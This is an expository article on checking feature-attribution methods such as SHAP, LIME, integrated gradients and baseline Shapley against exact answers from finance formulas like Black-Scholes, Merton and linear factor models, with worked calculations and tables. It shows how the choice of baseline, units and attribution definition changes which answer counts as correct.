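# Testing feature-attribution methods against finance models with known formulas

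## What feature attribution is and why a known finance formula can test it

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that measure how much each input of a model contributed to one output. If the model scores loan applications, the output might be an applicant's estimated chance of default, and the attribution would divide that estimate among income, loan size, credit history and the other inputs. Analysts mostly use attributions on models too complicated to read, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Two of the most common methods are SHAP, which builds on a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single prediction.

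Feature-attribution methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 of them had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them accepted that the raw numbers would differ, because LIME and SHAP use different units. They considered explanations to disagree when the top inputs were different, were ranked in a different order, or had opposite signs.

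Attribution methods still disagree on credit models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a model of loan default on a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications and ranked its inputs with SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the rank correlation between their orderings was only 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero on these data. LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings are averaged over many applicants, so they don't show how much the methods disagree on any one applicant.

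A lender cannot check which ranking is right, because nobody knows the true contributions for a model trained on real applicants. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these tools. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

One way around this problem is to use a case where the correct answer can be derived mathematically, and finance has several. A tester can generate prices from a known formula, train a network on them, apply the attribution method to the network, and compare the result with the attributions the formula implies.

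### The smallest case: a bond

A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment, c, at a date T years away and pays nothing before then. If the interest rate is a constant r, compounded continuously, the bond is worth today

c·exp(−rT)

where exp is the exponential function. A promise of 100 in ten years is worth 81.87 when the rate is 2% and 60.65 when it is 5%. The fall of 21.22 is due to the interest rate, since nothing else changed. A method that blamed part of it on the size of the payment would be wrong.

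Attribution gets harder when two inputs change at once. A five-year bond at 2% is worth 90.48, while a ten-year bond at 5% is worth 60.65. If the rate changes first, it accounts for 12.60 of the drop and the maturity for 17.23. If the maturity changes first, it accounts for 8.61 and the rate for 21.22. The ranking of the two inputs depends on the order of the changes, even though every number comes from the formula and no neural network is involved.

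So two attributions can disagree without either containing a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct. This limits a formula's use as an answer key, because the formula cannot show which definition of "contribution" a user should want. But once the tester has chosen a definition, the formula gives one number per input, and the tester can compare it with the output of a method designed to compute it.

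### The explanation, the network and the formula

When an attribution on a trained network looks wrong, the method may have misdescribed the network, or the network may have learned something its makers did not intend. Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, give the example of an image classifier that relies on a cat's collar instead of the cat itself. An attribution that highlights the collar looks wrong but describes this classifier correctly.

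A tester must therefore check separately whether the explanation describes the network and whether the network describes the formula. The distinction also applies outside finance. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts applicants, who want to know why a model made its prediction about them, with scientists, who want to know which inputs really drive an outcome, and finds that different versions of the Shapley value suit the two purposes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, call an explanation faithful when it matches the model, and a model reliable when its predictions match what happens. They argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not show how the phenomenon works, because a model can produce the right outputs through a different mechanism.

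Some evidence suggests that models can agree on a prediction while relying on different inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that agreed on a prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three top inputs differed, and in 8.0% the models had no top input in common. Ten runs of SHAP's version for decision trees on the same model and input gave identical numbers, so sampling noise did not cause the differences. But these models only had to agree on a prediction. A network that closely fits a smooth price formula over a wide range of inputs has much less room to use those inputs differently from the formula.

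Oh and Jin find that ordinary scientific use of feature attribution lacks an outside premise, either independent theory about the phenomenon or evidence from systems whose structure is already known. A tester working with a finance formula has that premise. Because the formula generated the data, it is the phenomenon, and the tester can compare the network with it directly.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, a set of benchmark tests for attribution methods, warn that "true" attributions derived from synthetic data may not match a network that learned the data imperfectly. They therefore build most of their networks by hand, so that they know the inner workings too. A tester who uses a trained network has to measure how far it differs from the formula, and account for that difference before concluding that the attribution method is wrong.

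### Options and the Black-Scholes formula

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price, called the strike. A call is the right to buy, and a put is the right to sell. The holder of a European option can exercise it only on one date, the maturity. On that date, a call with strike K pays the stock price minus K, or nothing if the stock price is below K. The problem is to work out what the option is worth today.

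Krainer (1998), in *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics*, illustrates the reasoning with a stock that trades at $20 and will be worth either $25 or $15 after one period. The risk-free interest rate for that period is 5%. Suppose an investor buys three shares and ten puts with a strike price of $18. If the stock rises, the shares are worth $75 and the puts are worth nothing. If it falls, the shares are worth $45 and the puts pay $30, for the same total of $75. A certain $75 next period is worth $71.43 today. The three shares cost $60, so the ten puts must cost $11.43, or $1.14 each.

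The calculation did not use the probability that the stock rises. This is useful for testing because it means that some quantities that sound relevant do not affect the answer.

Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton extended the argument in 1973 to a market where people trade continuously. If the interest rate and the stock's volatility are constant and the stock pays no dividend, a European call is worth

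C = S·N(d₁) − K·exp(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the stock price today, K the strike, T the time to maturity in years, r the interest rate, and σ (sigma) the volatility, which is the yearly standard deviation of the stock's returns. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. If S and K are both 100, T is one year, r is 5% and σ is 20%, then d₁ is 0.35, d₂ is 0.15 and the call is worth 10.45.

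The partial derivatives of an option's price are known as the Greeks. Each one measures how fast the price changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Delta, the derivative with respect to the stock price, equals N(d₁) for a call, or 0.64 in the example, so a one-unit rise in the stock price adds about 0.64 to the option's price. Vega, the derivative with respect to volatility, is 37.5, or roughly 0.38 per percentage point. Gamma is the rate at which delta changes as the stock price moves. A Greek describes the effect of a small move away from one point, so a further rule is needed to convert it into a share of the price. Attribution methods differ partly in which rule they use.

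### Closed form, implied volatility and calibration

Black-Scholes is a closed-form formula, meaning a finite expression in standard functions. N is itself an integral, but by convention it counts as a standard function, like the logarithm. Other pricing models, such as the Heston model, are harder to evaluate. The Heston model drops the assumption of constant volatility and lets the variance of the stock's returns move randomly while tending back towards a long-run level. It has five parameters: the starting variance, the long-run level, the speed of reversion to that level, the volatility of the variance, and the correlation between shocks to the variance and shocks to the stock.

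Heston's option price contains an integral that a computer has to approximate, although people often call this price closed-form too. In *Shapley-based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models*, Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon (2026) approximate the integral with the COS method, which replaces it with a sum of cosine terms. The reference answer in a Heston test therefore has a small numerical error, which the tester can reduce with more computation but should keep in mind.

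Volatility is the only one of the five Black-Scholes inputs that nobody can look up, so traders infer it from the option's market price. An option's implied volatility is the value of σ at which Black-Scholes gives that price. If the call in the example traded at 14.23 instead of 10.45, its implied volatility would be 30%. If the model were exactly true, every option on the same stock would have the same implied volatility. In real markets, it varies with strike and maturity, and its values over a grid of strikes and maturities form the implied volatility surface.

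Calibration is the search for model parameters that reproduce a given set of option prices or implied volatilities. The traditional method is to try parameters, compare the model's surface with the market's, adjust the parameters and repeat. A neural network can instead take the surface as input and return the parameters in one pass. An attribution then measures how much each point on the surface contributed to an estimated parameter, such as the correlation.

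Testing attributions on a calibration network differs from testing them on a network trained on option prices. A network trained on Black-Scholes prices computes the same thing as the formula, so its attributions should match the formula's. A calibration network works in the opposite direction to the pricing formula, from surface to parameters, and the tester has no ready-made expression for what it should compute. The data are as exact as the pricing method allows, but the tester has to check the attributions less directly, relying more on what specialists know about how each parameter shapes the surface.

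### Why finance suits the purpose

The Black-Scholes formula calculates an option's price from just five inputs, each with a plain meaning, whereas an image classifier may take thousands of pixels that mean little individually.

The formula's derivatives are known too, so a tester can check the network's derivatives as well as its outputs. *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance* (2026) trained networks on Black-Scholes call prices and compared the networks' Greeks with the exact ones. Some networks also had exact delta and vega as training targets. Putting more weight on those targets reliably made vega more accurate, but the benefit to delta wore off, and gamma, which was not a target, became much less accurate. A network can evidently get closer to the formula on one derivative and further from it on another, and a tester can check for this before running any attribution method.

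A formula can also produce as many examples as the tester wants, without measurement error and over any range of inputs. For calibration, there is hardly any alternative to simulated data. Afzali and colleagues train on simulated surfaces because, as they point out, the true parameters of surfaces observed in the market are unknown.

Finally, practitioners have firm expectations about how prices respond to inputs. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, treat the derivatives of pricing formulas as the field's domain knowledge, and note that financial institutions limit traders' exposure to each Greek. A call gains value when the stock rises, and a bond loses value when interest rates rise, so an attribution with the opposite sign would look wrong to a practitioner without any calculation. Chen and Gao cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed after neglecting the risk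 in a portfolio extremely sensitive to interest rates. An attribution that understated the role of the interest rate would hide the same kind of exposure. These expectations are a weaker check than a computed answer, because an attribution can have every sign right and still be far off in size.

Brigo and colleagues chose the Heston model as their benchmark because specialists understand it well. The researchers say attribution methods in finance can be checked against what people already know about a model, or used to learn how a model behaves when people don't understand it.

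A method that passes a test on a known formula will not necessarily work on a model whose workings are unknown. A Black-Scholes price is a smooth function of five inputs that a tester can vary one at a time. A lender's default model may have dozens of inputs, many of which rise and fall together, and its output may jump at thresholds. A method could do well on the formula because the formula lacks those complications. Testers can find out by adding them to the formula one by one, while the right answer is still known.

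## Deciding which numbers count as the right answer

Like the bond formula, Black-Scholes gives a price but no rule for dividing it among the inputs. Each attribution method has its own rule, and applying that rule to the formula without approximation gives an exact attribution. A tester therefore has to choose which question the attribution should answer before deciding which numbers are correct.

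A call option has a strike of 100 and one year to maturity, and the interest rate is zero. In a calm market, the stock trades at 100 with a volatility of 0.20, and the call is worth 7.97. In a more turbulent market, the stock trades at 110 with a volatility of 0.40, and the call is worth 22.11. The turbulent values are the explained point, and the calm values are the baseline they are compared with. Strike, maturity and interest rate are the same in both markets, so only the stock price and the volatility can account for the rise of 14.14.

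Some definitions also need the prices at the two mixed points, where one input has changed and the other has not:

| | Volatility 0.20 | Volatility 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at 100 | 7.966 | 15.852 |
| Stock at 110 | 14.292 | 22.108 |

As a check on the last of these, d₁ is (ln 1.1 + 0.08)/0.4 = 0.4383 and d₂ is 0.0383, so the call is worth 110 × 0.66941 − 100 × 0.51527 = 22.108.

### Raw gradient and gradient times input

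The raw gradient is the partial derivative of the model f with respect to one input, taken at the explained point x:

∂f/∂xᵢ

The raw gradient with respect to an input measures how fast the output would change if that input moved slightly. For an option price, the raw gradients are the Greeks. Here delta is 0.67 and vega is 39.9. These numbers do not add up to the price or to the change in price, and are not meant to. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) accepts gradients as a measure of how much a small perturbation would affect the output, but not as a way to determine which input influenced it.

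Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Over ten years, each dollar in the first grows to 1.05 dollars and each dollar in the second grows to 10. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these derivatives and choose the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000. This reverses the ranking, even though the model is linear and fully known.

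The contributions in that example come from multiplying each derivative by the value of its input. This is the definition of gradient times input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model without a constant term, multiplying each input by its gradient divides the output exactly among the inputs, assuming the natural comparison is with all inputs at zero. For other models, the attributions' total can be far from the output. In the option example, the stock price gets 110 × 0.6694 = 73.6 and volatility gets 0.40 × 39.87 = 15.9, though the call is worth only 22.11. The strike, which did not change, would get −51.5. The method implicitly compares the call with one whose strike is zero, which no trader has in mind.

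### Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients

Two other definitions measure how much each input contributed to the change in output from the baseline to the explained point. Both need an explicit baseline, b, and divide the whole change among the inputs.

Baseline Shapley switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their explained values, records how much the output moves at each switch, and averages over all possible orders. With two inputs there are two orders, so the first input gets

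½[f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, b₂)] + ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(b₁, x₂)]

If the stock price changes first, it adds 14.292 − 7.966 = 6.326. If it changes second, it adds 22.108 − 15.852 = 6.256. The average is 6.29. For volatility, the two steps are 7.886 and 7.816, which average 7.85. The two averages add up to 14.14, which matches the full change of 22.108 − 7.966.

With n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

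The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the values being explained and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The calculation needs at most 2ⁿ outputs, or 32 prices for the five Black-Scholes inputs, which a computer can produce almost instantly.

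Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, along the straight line from the baseline to the explained point, and adds up the derivatives on the way:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

Delta rises from 0.54 to 0.67 along the line from the calm market to the turbulent one, and averages 0.617. Multiplied by the 10-point rise in the stock, that gives 6.17. Vega barely changes and averages 39.86, which gives 7.97 for the 0.20 rise in volatility. These contributions also add up to 14.14. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that contributions calculated this way add up to the total change for any smooth model. Software replaces the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps according to Sarpong and Commey, so the tester should use enough steps to make the approximation error in the answer key negligible.

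The two methods differ by 0.12 here because they pass through different prices. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the methods give identical results when the model is a sum of separate smooth functions of each input or a plain product of the inputs. A term such as x₁·x₂² is enough to make them differ. Black-Scholes fits neither pattern, so a tester should not treat one method's exact attribution as the right answer for the other, even if the gap is small at a given point.

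Chen and Gao found that baseline Shapley and integrated gradients gave qualitatively similar explanations of one call option on a network trained on 2008 option prices. However, baseline Shapley evaluates the model at points that mix baseline values with the option's own values, which can be a problem when some combinations of inputs never occur in the data. Integrated gradients uses only points on the straight line between the baseline and the option's inputs.

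### SHAP and LIME

SHAP often uses a set of background data, such as a sample of past option quotes, instead of a single baseline. It defines v(S) as the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their explained values and the others take their values from each background row in turn. The resulting attributions equal the average of the baseline Shapley values over all the background rows. They add up to the difference between the explained output and the average background output, so they explain why this price differs from the typical one. Another version of SHAP draws the absent inputs only from rows that resemble the explained point, which matters when inputs are correlated.

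The choice of background can determine the correct attributions. Suppose the background has two rows, both with the stock at 100, one with volatility at 0.20 and the other at 0.60. Volatility contributes 7.85 against the first row and −7.84 against the second, where it falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Its average contribution is 0.00, although vega is as large as before, because the option's volatility of 0.40 is midway between the two background values. The stock price gets 6.33.

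Kernel SHAP estimates these values by regression. It switches on various combinations of inputs, computes the average output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient per input. If d is the number of inputs, a combination with k of them switched on gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of d. The fit must also reproduce the outputs with all inputs on and all inputs off exactly. With these weights and every combination included, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP usually samples the combinations because there are too many to run, but a test on five inputs can include them all and so eliminate this source of error.

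LIME fits a linear model as well, but to points in a neighbourhood of the explained one. It generates perturbed inputs z, computes f(z) for each, and chooses coefficients a₀, a₁, …, aₙ to minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − a₀ − Σ aᵢzᵢ]² + a penalty for complexity

A common choice of weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/w²), where D is the distance from z to the explained point and w is the neighbourhood width. The attribution is the set of coefficients of the linear function that best approximates the model in this neighbourhood. These coefficients need not add up to any change in output.

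LIME's exact attribution therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood. In a very narrow neighbourhood, with no penalty, the coefficients approach the Greeks. In a wider one, they become averages. If the perturbed stock prices follow a normal distribution around the explained price and nothing else varies, LIME's coefficient for the stock is exactly the average delta over that distribution. For the call in the example, a standard deviation of 30 lowers the coefficient only from 0.67 to 0.62. The effect is greater where the price curve bends sharply. For a call with one week left, a strike of 100, the stock at 103 and volatility at 0.20, delta is 0.86, but a standard deviation of just 10 lowers LIME's coefficient to 0.61. A tester who compared LIME with delta in that case would report a large error even though LIME's coefficient was computed correctly.

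All these results come from the same formula and the same explained point:

| Definition | Stock price | Volatility | What the numbers add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.67 | 39.9 | Nothing in particular |
| Gradient times input | 73.6 | 15.9 | The output, if the model is linear with no constant |
| Baseline Shapley | 6.29 | 7.85 | The change of 14.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.17 | 7.97 | The change of 14.14 |
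| SHAP, two background rows | 6.33 | 0.00 | The gap of 6.33 from the average background price |
| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | 0.67 | 39.9 | Nothing in particular |

The top driver is the stock price in two rows and volatility in the other four.

### How the baseline and the units change the ranking

Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even when the definition stays the same. Suppose baseline Shapley is computed for the same call with a baseline of zero for both inputs, a common default in software. The call is worth nothing when the stock price is zero, and 10 when the stock price is 110 and volatility is zero. Baseline Shapley then attributes 16.05 to the stock price and 6.05 to volatility, so volatility falls from first place to second.

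Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that attribution is ill-defined without a baseline, even for a linear model. They trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures and explained its estimate of 15.4°C for 2022. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the credit went mainly to a broad band from 55°S to 55°N, where the planet holds most of its heat. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, it went to regions such as the Himalayas and eastern Asia, which helped the network distinguish a warmer climate from a cooler one. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks gave nearly identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more in this study than the choice between the two methods.

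In finance, the natural baseline depends on who needs the explanation. A trader explaining today's profit would use yesterday's closing values, while a risk manager might prefer an average over calm months. Chen and Gao used average values from the first trading day in their data and said other choices were possible.

The raw gradient depends on the unit of measurement. The vega of 39.9 is the change in price per whole unit of volatility, or 100 percentage points. If the data record volatility as 40 instead of 0.40, the same derivative is 0.399. Volatility, which was the top driver by a factor of 60, then ranks below the stock price, whose delta is still 0.67.

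Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients do not have this problem. Both satisfy affine scale invariance, which means their attributions stay the same when an input's unit or zero point changes, as in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients can still change under a nonlinear rescaling, such as replacing volatility with variance (volatility squared), because a straight line in one is a curve in the other. In the option example, this changes the result by less than 0.01.

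Changing an input's unit does not affect gradient times input, but changing its zero point does. Analysts usually standardise a network's inputs by subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Gradient times input on the standardised values equals the derivative multiplied by the input's distance from its average, so the training average becomes the baseline. In the example, if the average stock price were 100 and the average volatility 0.20, their attributions would change from 73.6 and 15.9 to 6.69 and 7.97, putting volatility ahead of the stock price. The answer key therefore has to use the same version of the inputs as the method.

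### Why scoring SHAP against the Greeks is unfair

The Greeks are the most familiar numbers that Black-Scholes provides, but they are the wrong answer key for SHAP. They measure how fast the option price changes with each input, while SHAP divides the price difference between two markets among the inputs. Suppose a tester runs Kernel SHAP on the formula itself, with the calm market as the only background row and every combination of inputs included. It returns exact attributions of 6.29 for the stock price and 7.85 for volatility. Scored against a delta of 0.67 and a vega of 39.9, these look badly wrong. If vega is stated per percentage point of volatility, SHAP's ranking looks wrong too, since the Greeks then put the stock price first. Better software or more sampling would not improve the score, because the attributions are already exact.

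Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) measured the opposite mismatch in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They built a function of 458 sea-surface temperatures by adding up a separate curve for each location, so they knew each location's true contribution. They trained a network on 900,000 simulated samples, and it explained about 99% of the variance in new ones. Across 100,000 test samples, the true contributions had an average correlation of almost zero with the raw gradients and about 0.8 with both gradient times input and integrated gradients. They wrote that gradients may still suit a study of sensitivity, which is different from attribution.

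The good score for gradient times input also depended on how the true contributions were defined. They were measured from a baseline of zero, as they are in this method, and every curve in that function passed through zero at an input of zero. In the option example, where a zero baseline makes little sense, the method assigns the stock price a contribution of more than three times the value of the call.

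*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends separate comparisons for methods that measure sensitivity and methods that measure the change in output. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, applied this separation to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. They used the equations to compute one reference answer for sensitivity, another for methods with a built-in baseline and a third for methods where the user chooses the baseline. They concluded that the families of methods measure different things and do not approximate a single true explanation. A Black-Scholes test can likewise use a separate set of correct answers for each definition of attribution.

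The Greeks can still help check a Shapley value if the tester divides each attribution by the size of the input's move from the baseline. This gives 0.63 per unit of stock price and 39.3 per unit of volatility, close to delta and vega. The match improves as the move gets smaller, because a smooth function is nearly linear over small moves. For large moves, the scaled attributions and the Greeks should differ, so the tester needs the exact Shapley value.

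A looser form of the same mistake is to compare a ranking with "theory" in general. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) reports that SHAP ranks time to maturity and strike among the most influential inputs of networks trained on option prices, and says this aligns well with classical option pricing theory. This agreement is weak evidence, because classical theory does not rank inputs until someone specifies a definition, a background and a range of options, and different specifications would make different rankings look correct.

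### The many Shapley values

Supporters of SHAP could reply that the Shapley value is the only correct division. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one way of dividing a group's winnings satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, players who contribute nothing get nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games. If the theorem applied directly to models, the tester would not have to choose which numbers count as the right answer.

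Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not single out one correct attribution. The theorem takes as given what every possible group of players would win. A pricing model does not define a price without a volatility, so someone has to decide what an absent input means. Researchers have retrained the model without it, replaced it with a baseline value, averaged over background data, and averaged only over cases that match the inputs still present. Each choice gives a unique Shapley value, but the values can be very different across choices, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" in the paper's words. In the option example, volatility's Shapley value was 7.85 with one background row and 0.00 with two. The two Shapley methods that Afzali and colleagues use on their calibration network also differ in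 how they assign a value to a group of inputs.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found a mistake in the theorem published with SHAP, which left out the condition of equal shares. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1, against a background where the inputs are nearly always 0. Shapley gives each input a third of the output. A rule that always switches the inputs on in the same order gives the whole output to the last one, but still meets the theorem's other conditions.

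They then prove that baseline Shapley, with the baseline made an explicit part of the problem, is the unique method under extra conditions, including affine scale invariance and a rule about how attributions respond when an input rises. If a condition called proportionality replaces that rule, the unique method is integrated gradients instead. Proportionality applies to models that depend only on the sum of their inputs, and requires each input's credit to be proportional to its size when the baseline is zero. For the cube of x₁ + x₂, with inputs of 5 and 1, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Even with the repaired theorems, the choice between the two methods depends on which condition seems more reasonable for the task.

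This argument refutes the claim that SHAP's output is the one correct explanation of a prediction. It is a much weaker objection to a test on a known formula, because the tester can fix the definition and the baseline before running anything. Sarpong and Commey's matching principle for comparing methods is that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both use the same baseline, treatment of absent inputs, path and perturbations.

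Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. A rejected loan applicant cannot change their age, so the explanation can use a baseline with the same age, which gives age an attribution of zero. An option test can likewise use the same strike and maturity in the baseline and the explained point, as in the example, so that the whole attribution goes to changes in market inputs.

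The order of events matters, because a tester who picks the baseline after seeing the results can make almost any method look good or bad. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, and several of its items could serve as a plan to write down in advance. For a Black-Scholes test, the plan would state:

- the output to explain, such as the price in dollars or the implied volatility
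- the inputs and their form, since a model may take the stock price and strike separately or only their ratio
- the baseline, or the exact rows of background data
- the treatment of absent inputs, and for LIME the distribution of perturbed points and the neighbourhood width
- the number of samples or integration steps

A tester who cannot decide between two definitions can compute the exact attributions under both and score each method against the one that matches its definition. Each exact attribution requires calculating only a few dozen prices or derivatives per explained point.

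## Choosing the formula and generating the data

The choice of formula determines which mistakes a test can catch. For example, a method that mishandles interactions between inputs will still pass a test on a formula that has no interactions. The data also matter, because a network trained on badly chosen examples may not learn to use an input that is in the formula.

### Linear factor models

A factor model explains a stock's return by its exposure to a few common influences, such as the return on the whole market. In the linear version, the return is

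r = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + noise

where each f is a factor and each β is the stock's sensitivity to it. The exact Shapley value of factor i, measured from average conditions, is

βᵢ · (fᵢ − mean of fᵢ)

Switching a factor from its mean to the value being explained changes the output by the factor's sensitivity times the difference between the two values. This change is the same whichever factors have already switched, so averaging over the orders in which they switch doesn't affect the result. Suppose a stock has a sensitivity of 1.2 to the market and 0.4 to a second factor. In one month the market returns 3%, against an average of 1%, and the second factor returns −1%, against an average of 0.5%. The market contributes 2.4 percentage points and the second factor −0.6, so the stock's expected return is 1.8 points above its average.

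Integrated gradients and Shapley values are the same for a linear formula, as they are for any sum of smooth functions that each depend on one feature, so a linear formula can't be used to distinguish the two definitions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computes integrated gradients directly for its linear model and integrates numerically only for its neural network. A linear formula is a good first test because a wrong baseline, a flipped sign or a mix-up between columns is obvious immediately.

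Factor models can also be nonlinear. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) simulated returns on 500 assets over 240 periods from three factors and 80 company characteristics, each expressed as a rank between 0 and 1. The simulation was meant to check confidence intervals, but its design would also suit an attribution test. One factor sensitivity is the product of two characteristics. For a company ranked 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second, with a baseline of 0.5 for both, the exact baseline Shapley values are 0.14 and −0.21. Another sensitivity is the average of all 80 squared characteristics. Every input affects it, but raising any one from 0.5 to 1 adds less than 0.01, so it would make little sense to test whether a method finds the top three inputs.

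### Black-Scholes: curvature and interaction

In Black-Scholes, the effect of each input depends on its own level and on the levels of the others. This dependence matters much more at some points than at others. In the earlier example, where the stock rose from 100 to 110 and volatility from 0.20 to 0.40, the two changes together added 14.14 to the call's value. Their separate effects sum to 14.21, so the interaction was only −0.07, and a method that ignored interactions would have done well in this case.

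A different pair of points makes a much harder test. The strike stays at 100, the maturity at one year and the interest rate at zero, but the stock rises from 80 to 100 and volatility from 0.10 to 0.40. The call is worth 0.04 at the baseline and 15.85 at the explained point. The stock's rise alone would add 3.95 and the rise in volatility alone would add 6.35. The remaining 5.51 is the interaction, which appears only when both change. Baseline Shapley splits the interaction equally, giving 6.70 to the stock and 9.11 to volatility. A tester can compute the interaction at every candidate point and include some where it is large.

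### The Merton model: a sign that changes

Robert Merton's default model treats a company as having a single debt that falls due on one date. The company defaults if its assets are then worth less than the debt. *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques* (2016) gives the probability of default as

PD = 1 − N( [ln(A/B) + (μ − σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T) )

where A is the value of the assets today, B the debt, μ the drift (the expected growth rate of the assets), σ the volatility of the assets, and T the time until the debt is due. With zero drift and one year to go, this simplifies to

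PD = 1 − N( ln(A/B)/σ − σ/2 )

If assets are 1.25 times the debt and volatility is 0.2, the term in brackets is 0.2231/0.2 − 0.1 = 1.016, and the probability of default is 0.155. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Assets/debt | Volatility 0.2 | Volatility 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.155 | 0.360 | +0.205 |
| 0.80 | 0.888 | 0.776 | −0.112 |

Higher volatility raises the first company's risk of default, because the company is safe as long as little changes. The second company will default unless its assets grow, so higher volatility improves its chances of avoiding default. Only volatility changes within each row, so baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both attribute the whole change in output to it.

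The derivative shows where the sign turns:

∂PD/∂σ = φ(d) · [ln(A/B)/σ² + ½]

Here d is the term in brackets and φ is the standard normal density, which is always positive. The sign changes where assets/debt equals exp(−σ²/2), which is 0.980 at a volatility of 0.2 and 0.923 at 0.4. If a company's ratio is between those two values, raising volatility from 0.2 to 0.4 first lowers its probability of default and then raises it. At a ratio of 0.95, for example, the probability falls from 0.639 at a volatility of 0.2 to 0.626 at 0.32, then rises to 0.629 at 0.4.

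A tester who expected volatility to raise default risk everywhere would mark a correct attribution for the second company as an error. If half the companies in a data set resembled the first row and half the second, volatility's average contribution would be about +0.05, which describes neither group. The mean absolute SHAP value, a common summary of importance, drops the sign. A tester using the Merton model therefore has to score each explained point separately.

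### Heston and credit scorecards

A network that takes the five Heston parameters as inputs and returns an option price raises no new problems in principle, though the calculations are slower. A calibration network is harder to test because, as Afzali and colleagues point out, different parameters can generate very similar surfaces. A strange attribution may then reflect a lack of information in the data, even if the method and the network both work as well as they can.

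A credit scorecard awards points for each of an applicant's characteristics, often using thresholds. Suppose a lender gives 20 points for an income of at least 50,000 and 15 points for a debt-to-income ratio below 0.40, and approves applicants with 30 points or more. The applicant whose result is being explained earns 51,000 and has a ratio of 0.30. The baseline applicant earns 40,000 and has a ratio of 0.60. Approval requires both sets of points, so baseline Shapley gives each input half the credit for the approval.

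Gradients don't help here because one more dollar of income almost never changes the decision. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Integrated gradients therefore returns zero for both inputs when applied to the formula, and these attributions don't add up to the change in the output. A network smooths each jump into a steep slope. When applied to the network, integrated gradients attributes nearly all of the change to income, because income crosses its threshold later on the straight line between the two applicants. A tester who wants to score integrated gradients should replace the jumps in the formula with smooth curves too.

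| Formula | What it adds | Exact attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear factor model | Nothing beyond the weights | Coefficient times distance from the mean |
| Black-Scholes | Curvature and interaction | At most 32 prices per explained point for baseline Shapley |
| Merton | An effect whose sign depends on the company | At most 32 probabilities per explained point for baseline Shapley |
| Heston | Parameters that nobody can observe | 32 numerical prices, or no ready answer for a calibration network |
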